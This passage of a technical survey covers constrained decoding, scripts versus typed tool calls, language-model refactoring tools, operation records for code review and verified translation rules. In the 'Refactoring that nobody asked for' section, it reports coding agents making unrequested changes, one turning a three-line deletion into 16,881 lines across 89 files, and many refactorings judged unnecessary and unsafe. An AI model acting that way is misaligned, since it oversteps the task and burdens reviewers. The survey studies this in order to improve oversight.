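Nguyen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the first two kinds cannot make a model less accurate. Let Z₁ be the total probability of the valid tokens at the first step of an answer, Z₂ at the second, and so on. Constrained decoding divides by the relevant Z at each step, so for any answer that the constraint allows:

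**new probability = old probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)**

No Z can be greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer rises or stays the same. The proof requires that the prompt and reasoning be the same in both cases and that the constraint allow the correct answer in the form the model would write it.

This casts doubt on the usual reading of Ray's calendar test. The model's output already fitted the schema every time without enforcement. If the prompts were the same and the decoder had allowed all of those outputs, the constraint could not have halved the model's accuracy. The decoder may have required a field order or layout that the model wouldn't have chosen. Ray did not trace the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two decoding programs enforced the schema. If such a mismatch caused the drop, developers can fix it without giving up the restriction.

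With matched prompts and formats, Nguyen and colleagues found that combined format and validity constraints consistently equalled or beat unconstrained writing. The validity constraints helped more reliably, by up to 17.4 points. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", a model correctly listed o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". When constrained to exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". Such a constraint gives the model a hint about the answer, so in some tasks the gain depends on extra information, but typed operations often contain similar hints. For example, a rename tool that accepts only the names of existing functions prevents the model from inventing one.

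Some of the gains from format constraints depend on strict grading. On school arithmetic problems answered in JSON, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without constrained decoding and 86.7% with it. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wraps its JSON in code fences, which a strict parser rejects, and that 88.4% of these rejected outputs contained a recoverable correct answer. A short script could remove the fences, so constrained decoding wasn't the only way to make the answers usable.

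#### Reasoning first

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the prompt and the decoder separately. In six open models, asking for a structured format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points before the decoder enforced anything. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. This second loss is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, because the models were reasoning inside the format, and a grammar can interfere with reasoning.

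The most extreme case was GPT-5.4-nano, whose accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML output. The model filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. This did not happen with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training had focused on JSON.

Most of the harm may come from making a model reason and format its answer at the same time, which would reconcile these findings. Separating the two tasks helped in every one of these studies that tried it. When Lee and colleagues let the open models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in two. In Ray's smaller follow-up test, the same two-step approach gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% for the strict schema. Nguyen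 and colleagues' smallest model solved 63.4% of arithmetic problems when it had to reason inside JSON and 75.8% when it reasoned freely before giving a constrained answer. A model with 9 billion parameters gained less, going from 91.9% to 93.9%.

More capable models seem to lose less performance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost nothing on average when Lee and colleagues' prompts asked for a format without enforcing it. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) disputes that such models are immune, reporting a loss of 5.3 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. It suggests that earlier tests were too easy to reveal the problem. Its comparison prompt gave the same information in ordinary prose, so extra length or detail in the prompt doesn't explain the loss.

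An overseer can avoid most of this cost by constraining only the final request. This doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as no software acts on the free text before the request. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to code or tool calls, where a constraint such as type checking can help a model get the content right.

### Ruling out badly typed code

Mündler and colleagues used constrained decoding to enforce TypeScript's type rules, which, as described earlier, cut compilation errors by more than half. When models wrote programs from a description, enforcing grammar alone would have prevented at most 9% of these errors on one benchmark and 5% on another.

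An ordinary type checker can't do this job because it judges only finished programs. The decoder needs to know whether an unfinished program can still become a well-typed one. In one example, a model had written:

```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

CodeLlama, one of the models, would have continued with `, 10)`. That is grammatical, but `parseInt` takes text and `num` is a number. The decoder searched for operations that turn a number into text and found `num.toString()`. It therefore rejected the comma and allowed the full stop that begins `.toString()`, which the model then wrote.

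The method samples a token, checks it and tries again if the check fails. For one small model, the first choice passed 99.4% of the time, so the decoder seldom had to try again. Even so, the checks made writing a program take about 39% longer on one benchmark and 52% longer on the other. Galeone and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown, between 3.6 and 8.2 times, for enforcing JSON with different software. They work for the company that developed the rival method in their paper, but the gap also suggests that the slowdown depends heavily on the implementation.

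The largest benefit came when models repaired programs that didn't compile, where the number of working repairs rose by a relative 37% on average. Mündler and colleagues' prototype covers only part of TypeScript, so they applied it only to programs that had failed to compile without it and kept the rest as the model wrote them. A tool that enforced types on every program would need to cover the whole language or reject some valid programs.

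### Scripts or tool calls

An agent can use its tools by making typed calls, each naming one tool and its inputs, or by writing a short script that calls them. Suppose it needs to find the largest unpaid invoice among 200 customers and has a tool that looks up one customer at a time. It could make 200 typed calls and read 200 results, or it could write a script that loops over the customers, then read one line of output.

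The 2024 paper that introduced CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing code, argued for scripts over typed tool calls. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, summarise its main result as up to 20% higher success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that need several tools. They then compared scripts with typed calls on 309 tasks, using 14 more recent models. Scripts did at least as well for 11 of the models, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points with scripts.

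The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost about 20 to 27 points with scripts. They often wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needed a real line break, which caused a syntax error. Patel and colleagues see this as a weakness of older models, but GPT-5.4-mini is newer than GPT-5, which gained from scripts.

Scripts also avoided a limit on how many calls a model could make at once. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out typed calls when a task needed about 70 of them in one step, but its scripts still made all 100 in the largest test. The tools in these experiments only recorded their inputs, so the results show whether the models requested the right calls, not whether they could complete real work.

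Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, used tools that did return data and make changes. The test simulated a company with 42 tools for jobs such as billing, chat and calendars, and a program checked the final state of the simulated company after each of 119 tasks. Rai published the main comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

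| Model | Typed calls | Scripts | Scripts, without descriptions of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Scripts used 70–90% fewer tokens, mainly because the model no longer had to read every tool's description and every result. The improvement for Gemma was small enough to be due to chance.

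The last column shows how much the scripts depended on good documentation. An agent making typed calls sees each result before deciding its next step, but a script has to handle results the model hasn't seen. Rai therefore added a description of what each tool returns, such as a list of invoices with named fields. Without these descriptions, two of the three models did worse with scripts than with typed calls.

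On this evidence, limiting an agent to one typed call at a time puts it at a disadvantage, at least for tasks with many steps. COMPILOT's models avoided much of that disadvantage because they could combine several loop transformations in a single request. However, Rai cites a study by Felendler and colleagues which found that scripts saved tokens and time but also gave attackers more ways to interfere.

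An overseer could allow something between single calls and unrestricted code. Like a user of the proof assistant LCF, an agent could write programs of any length, but in a language that can affect the outside world only by calling approved operations. The software would check each call's preconditions, so a loop could repeat permitted effects but not add new kinds. Rai's set-up, which wasn't built to provide this protection, ran each script as an ordinary process with limits on resources such as memory, so a script could presumably have done things that none of the 42 tools allowed.

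## Refactoring with language models: the model chooses, the tool executes

Refactoring tools can carry out a change, but somebody has to decide which code to rename, split or move. Language models are trained on a great deal of well-organised code, so researchers have tried letting a model make that decision and a refactoring tool make the edits.

### EM-Assist: filtering a model's suggestions

Pomian, Bellur and colleagues (2024), in *Together We Go Further*, built an early system of this kind, called EM-Assist. It suggests which lines of a long method to move into a new one with Extract Method. IntelliJ IDEA could already perform the extraction, but programmers had to choose the lines themselves. EM-Assist works as follows:

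1. It sends the long method to GPT-3.5 ten times, with two worked examples, and collects every range of lines that the model suggests extracting.
2. IntelliJ's code analysis discards the ranges that it can't extract without breaking the code.
3. EM-Assist discards ranges that contain a single line or at least 88% of the method, since extracting them would achieve little.
4. It adjusts some of the others. For example, if the line just above a range declares a variable that the range uses, EM-Assist includes that line, so the new method needs one input fewer.
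5. It ranks the suggestions, partly by how often the model repeated them.
6. The developer picks one, and IntelliJ makes the change.

The second step catches mistakes like this one:

```
while (hasNext()) {
    item = next();
    sum = sum + item.price;
}
print(sum);
```

A model might suggest extracting the last three lines into a new method because they all deal with the sum. But those lines start inside the loop and end outside it, so the new method would contain a closing bracket with no opening one. The step that rejects this suggestion also rejects any range of lines that would have to return two values, because a Java method can return only one.

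Pomian and colleagues tested EM-Assist on 1,752 extractions that programmers had made in open-source projects. GPT-3.5 produced 22,741 suggestions for them, of which 57.4% were invalid and 18.9% were valid but not useful. Using the remaining 23.7%, EM-Assist included the programmer's actual extraction among its top five suggestions in 53.4% of cases, compared with 39.4% for JExtract, an older tool with no language model.

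On a smaller collection of 122 methods, EM-Assist's lead over the best earlier tool shrank to 0.4 percentage points (63.0% against 62.6%), even though Pomian and colleagues had tuned EM-Assist's settings on those same methods. Without the adjustments and the ranking, EM-Assist would have scored only 37.4% there, so much of its success came from ordinary software.

Pomian and colleagues also contacted 20 programmers who had just added a long method to one of two projects run by JetBrains, the company that makes IntelliJ. Sixteen replied, and 13 agreed with at least one of the three suggestions they saw, although five of the 13 chose only "somewhat agree". Several of the researchers work for JetBrains.

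### MM-ASSIST: choosing from a list of real classes

Some of the same researchers then took on Move Method, which moves a method to a more suitable class. This is harder, because a large project may contain thousands of possible destinations. Batole, Bellur and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs, IDEs, and Semantic Embeddings for Automated Move Method Refactoring*, first showed GPT-4o one class at a time and asked which methods should move and where. It made 2,016 suggestions:

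| Outcome | Suggestions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The destination class didn't exist | 793 | 39% |
| The class existed, but the method couldn't move there | 443 | 22% |
| The method shouldn't move on its own | 371 | 18% |
| Valid | 409 | 20% |

The third group includes methods that only read or set one of their class's fields, because the field would have to move too.

Batole and colleagues' own system, MM-ASSIST, does much of its checking before the model chooses. In one example from the search engine Elasticsearch, the method `resolvePolicy` was in a class that handles query sessions. MM-ASSIST first sets aside methods it shouldn't move, such as constructors, tests and methods that a subclass can replace. It then compares each remaining method with its class using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a piece of code is about. The model ranks the methods that seem out of place.

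Next, MM-ASSIST lists possible destinations. For an ordinary method, these are the classes of the method's inputs and of the fields in its current class. IntelliJ checks which moves it can carry out. MM-ASSIST then sorts the valid destinations by how closely they resemble the method and gives the model summaries of the top ten or so. For `resolvePolicy`, the model chose the class that deals with policies, as Elasticsearch's developers had. GPT-4o on its own had also proposed a class called `PolicyUtils`, which didn't exist. MM-ASSIST's model couldn't make that mistake because it had to choose from the list.

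The developer sees at most three recommendations for each class. If the developer approves one, IntelliJ moves the method and updates the calls to it.

To test the system, Batole and colleagues collected 210 moves that programmers had made in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The table shows how often a tool's top three recommendations included both the right method and the right destination. A *static* method belongs to a class as a whole and can move almost anywhere in a project. "Small" classes have fewer than 15 methods.

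| Kind of move | Number | MM-ASSIST | GPT-4o alone | Best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method, small class | 38 | 80% | 58% | 33% |
| Ordinary method, large class | 70 | 36% | 8% | 9% |
| Static method, small class | 40 | 18% | 4% | 2% |
| Static method, large class | 62 | 15% | 1% | 1% |

Batole and colleagues emphasise the 80% in the first row. Weighting the four rows by size gives about 34% for all 210 moves. That is still far better than the alternatives, but MM-ASSIST missed about two-thirds of the programmers' moves.

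In a separate trial, 30 students, most of them with industrial experience, used MM-ASSIST on their own code for a week. They tried it on 350 classes and liked at least one recommendation for 290 of them, or 82.8%. They applied 216 refactorings, so for many classes they liked a recommendation but didn't apply it.

Neither evaluation measured whether the refactored programs behaved as before. Both systems rely on IntelliJ to preserve behavior, but its Extract Method has had bugs, including the one described earlier that removed the guard on an array access.

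### When the model rewrites the code itself

Without such a tool, a model has to write the refactored code itself. *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) tested how often this works by asking four models to refactor methods from ten Java projects. A refactored version counted as correct if it compiled and passed the project's tests for that code. GPT-4o did best, with a median of 80.8% correct across the projects, and the open model StarCoder2 did worst, with 66.1%. Including up to five worked examples in the prompt made no significant difference.

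Cordeiro and colleagues then looked for the causes of 300 failures by hand. Five kinds of largely clerical error made up 53% of the total:

- inconsistent renaming (15.3%)
- incomplete code (11.3%)
- faulty syntax or structure (9.7%)
- mishandled types (8.7%)
- variables used where the program doesn't define them (8%)

Refactoring tools exist largely to prevent errors like these. In another 24.3% of failures, the model had misunderstood the surrounding code or invented something that didn't fit it. Added functionality or variables accounted for 13.7%, and a working rename or move operation wouldn't add functionality either. The remaining 9% came from unhandled edge cases.

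Cordeiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that repairs many of the failed refactorings by restoring deleted import lines, adding missing brackets and correcting obvious type mismatches. It raised the share of correct refactorings from 68.4% to 80.3%. They then let a model read the error messages and try again up to ten times, which raised the share to 93.4%, though the tests may not cover everything the model changed.

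All four models are old, but newer ones can also damage the connections between files. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to refactor 150 Java files. With a plain prompt, the models kept all the public method signatures (the names and inputs that other code uses to call the methods) in 75.1% of cases. A workflow that planned each change and checked the result raised this to 92.0% and cut the median number of lines added or removed from 65 to 14. The models received only one file at a time, which didn't show which of its methods other files used.

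Language models can still break code when they are told how each file connects to the rest of its project. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) gave models this information in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*. Of the 1,455 refactorings the models produced, 7.3% broke at least one caller that the checking software could identify, and 19.9% failed an automatic indicator of unchanged behaviour. The software labelled 93.8% of the refactorings "high risk", a cautious warning that doesn't mean they failed. Only 65 refactorings had conclusive test results, and 60 of those passed, including 50 labelled high risk.

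#### Breaking changes in real projects

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, compared agents with people on real Python projects. They searched proposed changes for ones that could break other code, such as removing a public function or changing its inputs. The table gives the share of file changes that contained at least one:

| Purpose of the change | Agents | People |
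|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five types studied | 3.45% | 7.40% |

The fifth type is performance improvements. Agents were less likely than people to break something overall, but more likely to do so when refactoring. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of refactoring, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents are worse at the same job. The detector looked only at the text of each change, so it couldn't determine whether anyone used the affected function or whether the change was deliberate.

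A refactoring tool would prevent only some of these problems, because even a perfect one can't update other people's programs when an agent renames a public function. An overseer could add a precondition that forbids changes to public names. The agent would then need permission in the few cases where a change is worth the disruption.

### Refactoring that nobody asked for

Agents also refactor while doing other tasks. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete three lines of unused code and made 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. In another case, the task was to increase a time limit in a test, and the developers had to tell the agent to keep its changes to a minimum.

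Such extremes are unusual. Tian and colleagues examined 3,691 *patches*, or proposed code changes, that agents had written for 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects. None of the requests was mainly about refactoring, but the agents refactored some code in 21.4% of their patches. Human programmers did so in 36.7% of theirs.

The agents' refactoring seems to have been riskier than its frequency suggests. After adjusting for task difficulty, model and patch size, Tian and colleagues found that patches containing refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling. This is a correlation, and they found no significant link between refactoring and whether the patch solved the problem.

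They then asked two language models to judge whether each refactoring was necessary for the task and whether it was safe:

| Verdict | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and safe | 32.2% | 35.3% |
| Necessary but unsafe | 21.9% | 6.5% |
| Unnecessary but safe | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| Unnecessary and unsafe | 34.4% | 41.0% |
| Refactorings judged | 1,812 | 2,366 |

The refactorings came from patches by 12 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The percentages are the opinions of the two judges, which differed considerably on how many necessary refactorings were unsafe, but both rated only about a third of the refactorings as necessary and safe.

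Each judge then rewrote the patches it had criticised, except those that had already solved their task, removing unnecessary refactorings and repairing unsafe ones that the task required. The share that compiled rose from 19.8% to 29.6% with DeepSeek and from 18.9% to 47.0% with Gemini. But only 6 of DeepSeek's 476 patches and 16 of Gemini's 370 then passed all the tests. The judges may also have fixed unrelated errors while rewriting, so refactoring may not have caused the original failure in every patch that improved.

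One failed patch combined a faulty edit with a poor choice. The task was to let a class in Jackson, a Java library for handling data, update an existing object as well as create a new one. The successful patches added a second version of a method, with an extra input for the existing object. The failed patch added the input to the original method instead. Java required the class to keep the original version, so the code no longer compiled. A refactoring tool with adequate preconditions would have rejected that edit, but the agent would still have had to work out that it should write a second method.

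### Carrying out a refactoring and choosing one

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measured execution and choice separately. It collected 100 large refactorings from open-source projects in six programming languages. The original programmers changed an average of about 92 files and 2,605 lines per refactoring. Agents received either a detailed description of the change, averaging about 1,900 characters, or just a hint, about 38 characters long, indicating which part of the code needed attention.

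An agent scored zero on a task if its changes made more of the project's tests fail than usual. Otherwise, its score was the share of automatic rules that its code satisfied. Some rules checked that the old patterns were gone, and others checked that the new ones had appeared.

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 69.6%, while the other four agents scored between 10.7% and 34.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67.0% of the rules, but its changes passed the tests in only 43.0% of tasks, compared with 76.0% for GPT-5.2. In the individual cases Thillen and colleagues examined, GPT-5.2 made separate, targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project. Such commands can confuse different parts of the code that share a name, which a rename tool wouldn't do.

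With only a hint, the best score fell to 7.9%. GPT-5.2's score rose to 15.1% when it wrote a plan before starting. It reached 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a judge that knew the original refactoring picked the plan closest to it. Some agents fixed a minor detail, such as a misspelt class name, and ignored the larger problem. Others added a workaround to avoid updating hundreds of import lines.

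The agents' choices may have been reasonable despite these low scores, since there may be many good ways to improve a piece of code and the test rewarded only the one that a particular programmer had chosen. Thillen and colleagues don't know how well another programmer would have done with the same 38 characters. Newer models would probably score higher on both tests. But a refactoring tool would help only with execution, and on this evidence choosing a refactoring is harder than carrying it out.

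A poor choice matters less if a reliable tool carries it out. The team may end up with a method in an odd place, but the billing program will still issue the same invoices, and the team can move the method back.

None of these experiments compared the same agent on the same refactorings with free editing and with only a refactoring tool. A demonstration by Kiro's vendor did, but only for a single rename. The case for the tool therefore depends on the kinds of error that agents make when they edit freely, many of which a working tool would prevent.

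### How much of the work is refactoring?

One refactoring in Thillen and colleagues' collection replaced a general function for looking up data with several specialised ones, each for a different part of the program. Ordinary editors have no command for refactorings like this, because the right replacement depends on the project. A team could write a rewriting rule for it, or have a model draft one, but someone would have to check the rule before relying on it.

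The tests of EM-Assist don't show how common such cases are, because Pomian and colleagues removed every extraction that IntelliJ couldn't perform automatically. Their 53.4% figure measures only how well EM-Assist chooses among changes that IntelliJ supports.

Much maintenance work isn't refactoring. None of these studies measured how much is, but two figures they cite allow a rough estimate. Tian and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 15.8% of *commits* (saved sets of changes) mixed refactoring with other work. Ferdous and colleagues cite a study by Horikawa and colleagues, which found that just over 53% of coding agents' refactoring took place in commits that were mainly about something else. If the same split applied to the commits in the earlier research, about 14% of them would be devoted to refactoring.

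This estimate combines data on people and agents and counts commits instead of hours, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large. Even if it were twice as large, an agent limited to refactoring operations could complete only a minority of maintenance jobs by itself.

It could still do part of many others. An agent adding a new feature could first reorganise the code through a refactoring tool, commit the result, and then write the feature freely in a second commit. The tool's guarantee would cover the first commit, so the team would need to check only the second for changes in behaviour. This works only if the agent can't edit files directly during the first stage.

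## What a reviewer can see in a record of operations

An AI agent that refactors code through a tool can leave a list of the operations it requested. The seventh premise of the argument is that people can review such a list more easily than code the agent wrote freely. A reviewer needs to see what the agent did, replay the work to confirm that the record is accurate, and judge whether the agent should have done it. The record makes seeing and replaying much easier but helps less with judging.

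### The rename as a diff and as a record

Suppose that each of the 57 files in the billing program calls `calc` once, and that the function is defined in another file. Renaming the function to `total` then changes 58 lines. Reviewers usually read code changes as a *diff*, which shows each changed line before and after the change, so this diff has 116 lines. With the usual three unchanged lines above and below each change, the reviewer has 464 lines to read.

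A record of the same change could have four lines:

```
start:      version 812
operation:  rename(function calc, total)
tool:       rename tool, release 3.1
result:     version 813
```

Software can check this record by running the same release of the tool on version 812 with the same request and comparing the output with version 813. If the two match exactly, the agent made the rename and no other change. If the agent also altered a rounding rule, the comparison shows that line, so the reviewer doesn't have to search 464 lines for it.

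The reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent's log, because replaying the logged operations and comparing the result with the agent's output would expose a false entry. The reviewer still has to trust the rename tool, since replaying a faulty operation reproduces the fault.

Replaying also requires a tool that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may write different code the second time, so running the model again doesn't confirm much. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer who has a compact diff and passing tests but may still be unable to tell whether another run would give the same result, or whether they have seen the riskiest decisions.

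Someone still has to decide whether `total` is a good name and whether anyone wanted the change. If an agent renames `sendToOutsideServer` to `saveBackup`, a replay will confirm only that the tool made the rename correctly.

### Tools that find refactorings for reviewers

Human programmers often refactor by hand while making other changes, which leaves no record of operations. Researchers have built tools that compare the old and new code to work out which refactorings took place.

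In *Refactoring-aware code review*, Ge, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) first studied what 35 developers wanted from a refactoring-aware review tool. According to *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021), 33 of them thought that refactorings could slow down the review of other changes, and 32 thought that automatic detection might help. Ge and colleagues then built ReviewFactor, which separates refactorings from other changes so that a reviewer can look at each separately.

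In two open-source projects, ReviewFactor found refactorings in 39% of commits, but they made up only 4.6% of the changed lines, so hiding them all would have saved reviewers little reading. The tool recognised just five kinds of refactoring, and one that recognised more would find more. Still, *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024) points out that refactoring labels cannot describe many code changes.

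RefactoringMiner, a later tool for Java, matches statements in the old code with statements in the new and applies rules to detect refactorings. Brito and Valente report that it recognises 40 kinds of refactoring, that it finds 94% of the refactorings present, and that 99.6% of those it reports are real. RefactorInsight, a tool built on it, adds the detected refactorings to the change history in a programmer's editor.

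#### Eight developers, three months

Brito and Valente's tool, RAID, adds a button marked "R" to GitHub's diffs wherever it detects a refactoring. Clicking the button opens a window that lines up the old and new code. When a programmer moves a function to another file, an ordinary diff shows the whole function twice, while RAID's window highlights only the lines that changed during the move.

Eight professional developers used RAID for three months on four projects written in Go. They created 325 pull requests (proposed changes for colleagues to review), 84 of which contained refactorings. The table shows the median number of changed lines a reviewer had to read for each refactoring:

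| Refactoring | Number | Ordinary diff | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 32 | 14.5 | 2 |
| Extract Function | 44 | 113 | 55 |

These two kinds accounted for 76 of the 685 refactorings in the study. Most of the rest were renames and changes to a function's inputs. Brito and Valente say RAID doesn't improve on an ordinary diff for either of these. RAID adds buttons to the diff without removing any lines, so a reviewer would still see all 464 lines of the `calc` rename.

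All eight developers considered RAID an improvement. But the study had no control group, and it didn't measure how long complete reviews took or how many mistakes reviewers missed. Brito and Valente checked the moves and extractions by hand and found that RAID had mislabeled 10 of them, or 13.2%. A reviewer who skipped code because of a wrong label could miss a real change.

An agent's record has an advantage over these detectors because it lists the operations the agent requested, so nobody has to guess them. Detection can also be combined with replay. If an agent edits files by hand, a detector can suggest that the change was a rename, and a rename tool can then try to reproduce it. If the suggestion were wrong, the tool's output would differ from the agent's edit, and the reviewer would not be misled.

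GitClear's *30% Less is More* estimates that, across 12,683 pull requests, GitClear's diff tool could reduce the lines to review by 22–31% compared with GitHub's. GitClear was studying its own product, and fewer lines don't necessarily mean a faster or more accurate review.

### Whether reviewers find more mistakes

The most relevant controlled experiment involved code written by people. Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review two changes to a small Java game. One was a refactoring that moved a method's logic into a parent class, and the other gave an enemy new behaviour. The changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and included three planted faults. Half of the reviewers received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them separately.

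| | Mixed together | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The two groups also showed no significant difference in understanding when asked about the purpose of the changes. Both missed more than half of the planted faults, even though the changes were small and the reviewers knew they were looking for errors.

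The experiment doesn't directly test an operation record, because both groups had to review the same lines of code. Hiding the refactoring might have saved time, but it might also have led reviewers to miss faults. Di Biase and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when changes were separated.

No published controlled trial seems to have compared diffs with operation records for changes written by AI. Such a trial could give one group of reviewers ordinary diffs and another group a replayed list of operations, plus a diff of any changes not produced by those operations. It should measure how long reviewers take, how many planted faults they find and how many false alarms they raise. Some faults should be in the changes made outside the operations and others in the operations, such as a misleading rename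 or a bug in the tool. If the operations contained no faults, reviewers could score well by trusting the record without checking it.

The trial would also need to be larger. If reviewers find 45% of faults with a diff and 60% with a record, it would need about 170 chances to find a fault in each group to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. That is four times as many as di Biase and colleagues had.

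### Reviewing a rule instead of every edit

Many useful changes have no ready-made operation. For example, a team may want to replace an outdated function call in 2,000 places, each with different inputs. A model could make every edit itself, but if it writes a rule that ordinary software then applies everywhere, the reviewer can check the rule once instead of checking 2,000 edits.

Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with a language model, Llama 3.1, in *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*. They gave the model examples of Python code before and after a change. The model described the change in words, then wrote a program to perform it. Software ran that program on ten examples and reported any failure, and the model could try again up to 50 times.

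Across 16 kinds of change, the rules averaged 95% precision, compared with 60% when the same model edited each program directly. A result counted as correct only if it matched the expected code, so some direct edits counted as wrong may have been valid code written another way. The rules missed about 1% of the places that needed changing, while direct editing missed none.

The average rule was 34 lines long, and the test programs averaged 11 lines. By that count, a reviewer would read less by checking the rule instead of the programs once it had been applied to at least four of them. Each line of a rule is probably harder to check, though, because the reviewer has to imagine all the code it could apply to. The only checks these rules had passed were also tests. One of the 16 rules duplicated loops on purpose, which changes what a program does, so writing a change as a rule doesn't make it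 safe.

#### Rules that match too much or too little

Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026), in *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, repeated the idea with newer models and three existing languages for rewriting code. Each model saw one change that a programmer had made and wrote rules to reproduce it. Depending on the language and the kind of change, between 68% and 100% of GPT-5.4's rules could run. One rule that the paper gives as an example is, slightly simplified:

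```
find:     $LHS = $OBJ.fit_transform($ARG)
replace:  $LHS = $OBJ.fit_transform($ARG.astype(np.float32))
```

Words that begin with a dollar sign are blanks that match any code. The rule converts data to a less precise number format before a machine-learning library processes it. That may be the right fix in one place, but the pattern matches every similar line in the project, including lines where the lost precision matters. A reviewer therefore needs to see where the rule will apply as well as what it does.

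Rules can also be too specific to save any work. Among the rules that had correctly reproduced a bug fix, GPT-5.4's typical rule matched only one place in the whole collection. Rules for replacing one software library with another matched more places, with medians between 2 and 12. A rule that matches one place is an edit in a different notation, so an agent that could add such rules without proving anything about them would be writing free-form code again.

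### ForTress: translating Fortran through rules

*ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to translating scientific programs from Fortran, an old programming language, to Python. A model, Claude Opus 5.5, writes translation rules, and ordinary software applies them. Each rule has a pattern to match in the Fortran code, a *guard* that limits when the rule applies, and the Python code to produce. If no rule fits, the software reports the gap instead of guessing, and the model writes or revises a rule.

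Dai and colleagues' main example is Fortran's rounding function, ANINT. Python's `np.round` looks like the obvious translation, but it treats halves differently:

| Input | Fortran's ANINT | Python's `np.round` |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| −2.5 | −3 | −2 |

Fortran rounds halves away from zero, while `np.round` rounds them to the nearest even number. In a program for modelling materials, replacing Fortran's rounding with `np.round` changed three results from −4 to 4. When Opus 5.5 translated 50 snippets that used ANINT or a related function, it got an average of 34.5 wrong.

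For many rules, the model also writes a statement in Lean that the translation preserves the program's meaning, then tries to prove or refute it. Lean accepted a proof that the `np.round` rule is wrong, with the input 2.5 as a counterexample. The model wrote a replacement that cuts off the fractional part and moves the result 1 further from zero if that part was at least a half. Lean then accepted a proof that this version is right for every real number. Once the rule is correct, the translator uses it everywhere.

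ForTress accumulated 193 rules from 15 scientific programs and used them to translate 1,015 of the 1,021 routines that its tests reached, about 105,000 lines of Fortran, into Python. Under the recorded settings, the Python versions exactly matched the results of the originals on every test. For 14 of the 15 programs, more than 90% of the kinds of rule needed also occurred in the other programs. The model cost $960 to run, compared with $1,721 for a version that wrote the Python directly and failed some tests.

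Dai and colleagues divide their checks on the rules into 188 records, which had reached different stages:

| Status | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved under the standard assumptions | 80 |
| Proved under extra conditions | 41 |
| Needs a fuller model of the languages or guarantees from outside | 25 |
| Unfinished | 42 |

One of the extra conditions concerns array sections. In Fortran, `a(1:-1)` is an empty section, but a negative index in Python counts back from the end, so the translation may select real data. The proof assumes that the indexes stay within the array. Either the guard has to enforce this or somebody has to guarantee it.

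People still had to check that the Lean definitions describe Fortran and Python accurately, and that each statement matches the rule that actually runs. This took about one person-week, or roughly 13 minutes per record. At the pace of di Biase and colleagues' reviewers, reading 105,000 lines once would take nearly six weeks, and those reviewers missed more than half of the faults. The comparison overstates ForTress's advantage, because the 42 unfinished records were still unresolved after that person-week. But the next program will need few new rules, so its owners could reuse most of that work.

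### RuleScript: proving a database rule for every query

*An Extensible and Verifiable Language for Query Rewrite Rules* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleScript, a language in which every rule must pass an equivalence prover before a database uses it. The prover, QED, is the one that could confirm only some of the rewrites that language models produced for particular queries. Here it checks each general rule once, so the database doesn't have to prove anything while people wait for their results.

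One rule concerns a shop that wants to know how much each customer who has left a one-star review has spent. The original query adds up every customer's orders, then drops the customers without such a review. The faster query drops those customers' orders first and adds up the rest.

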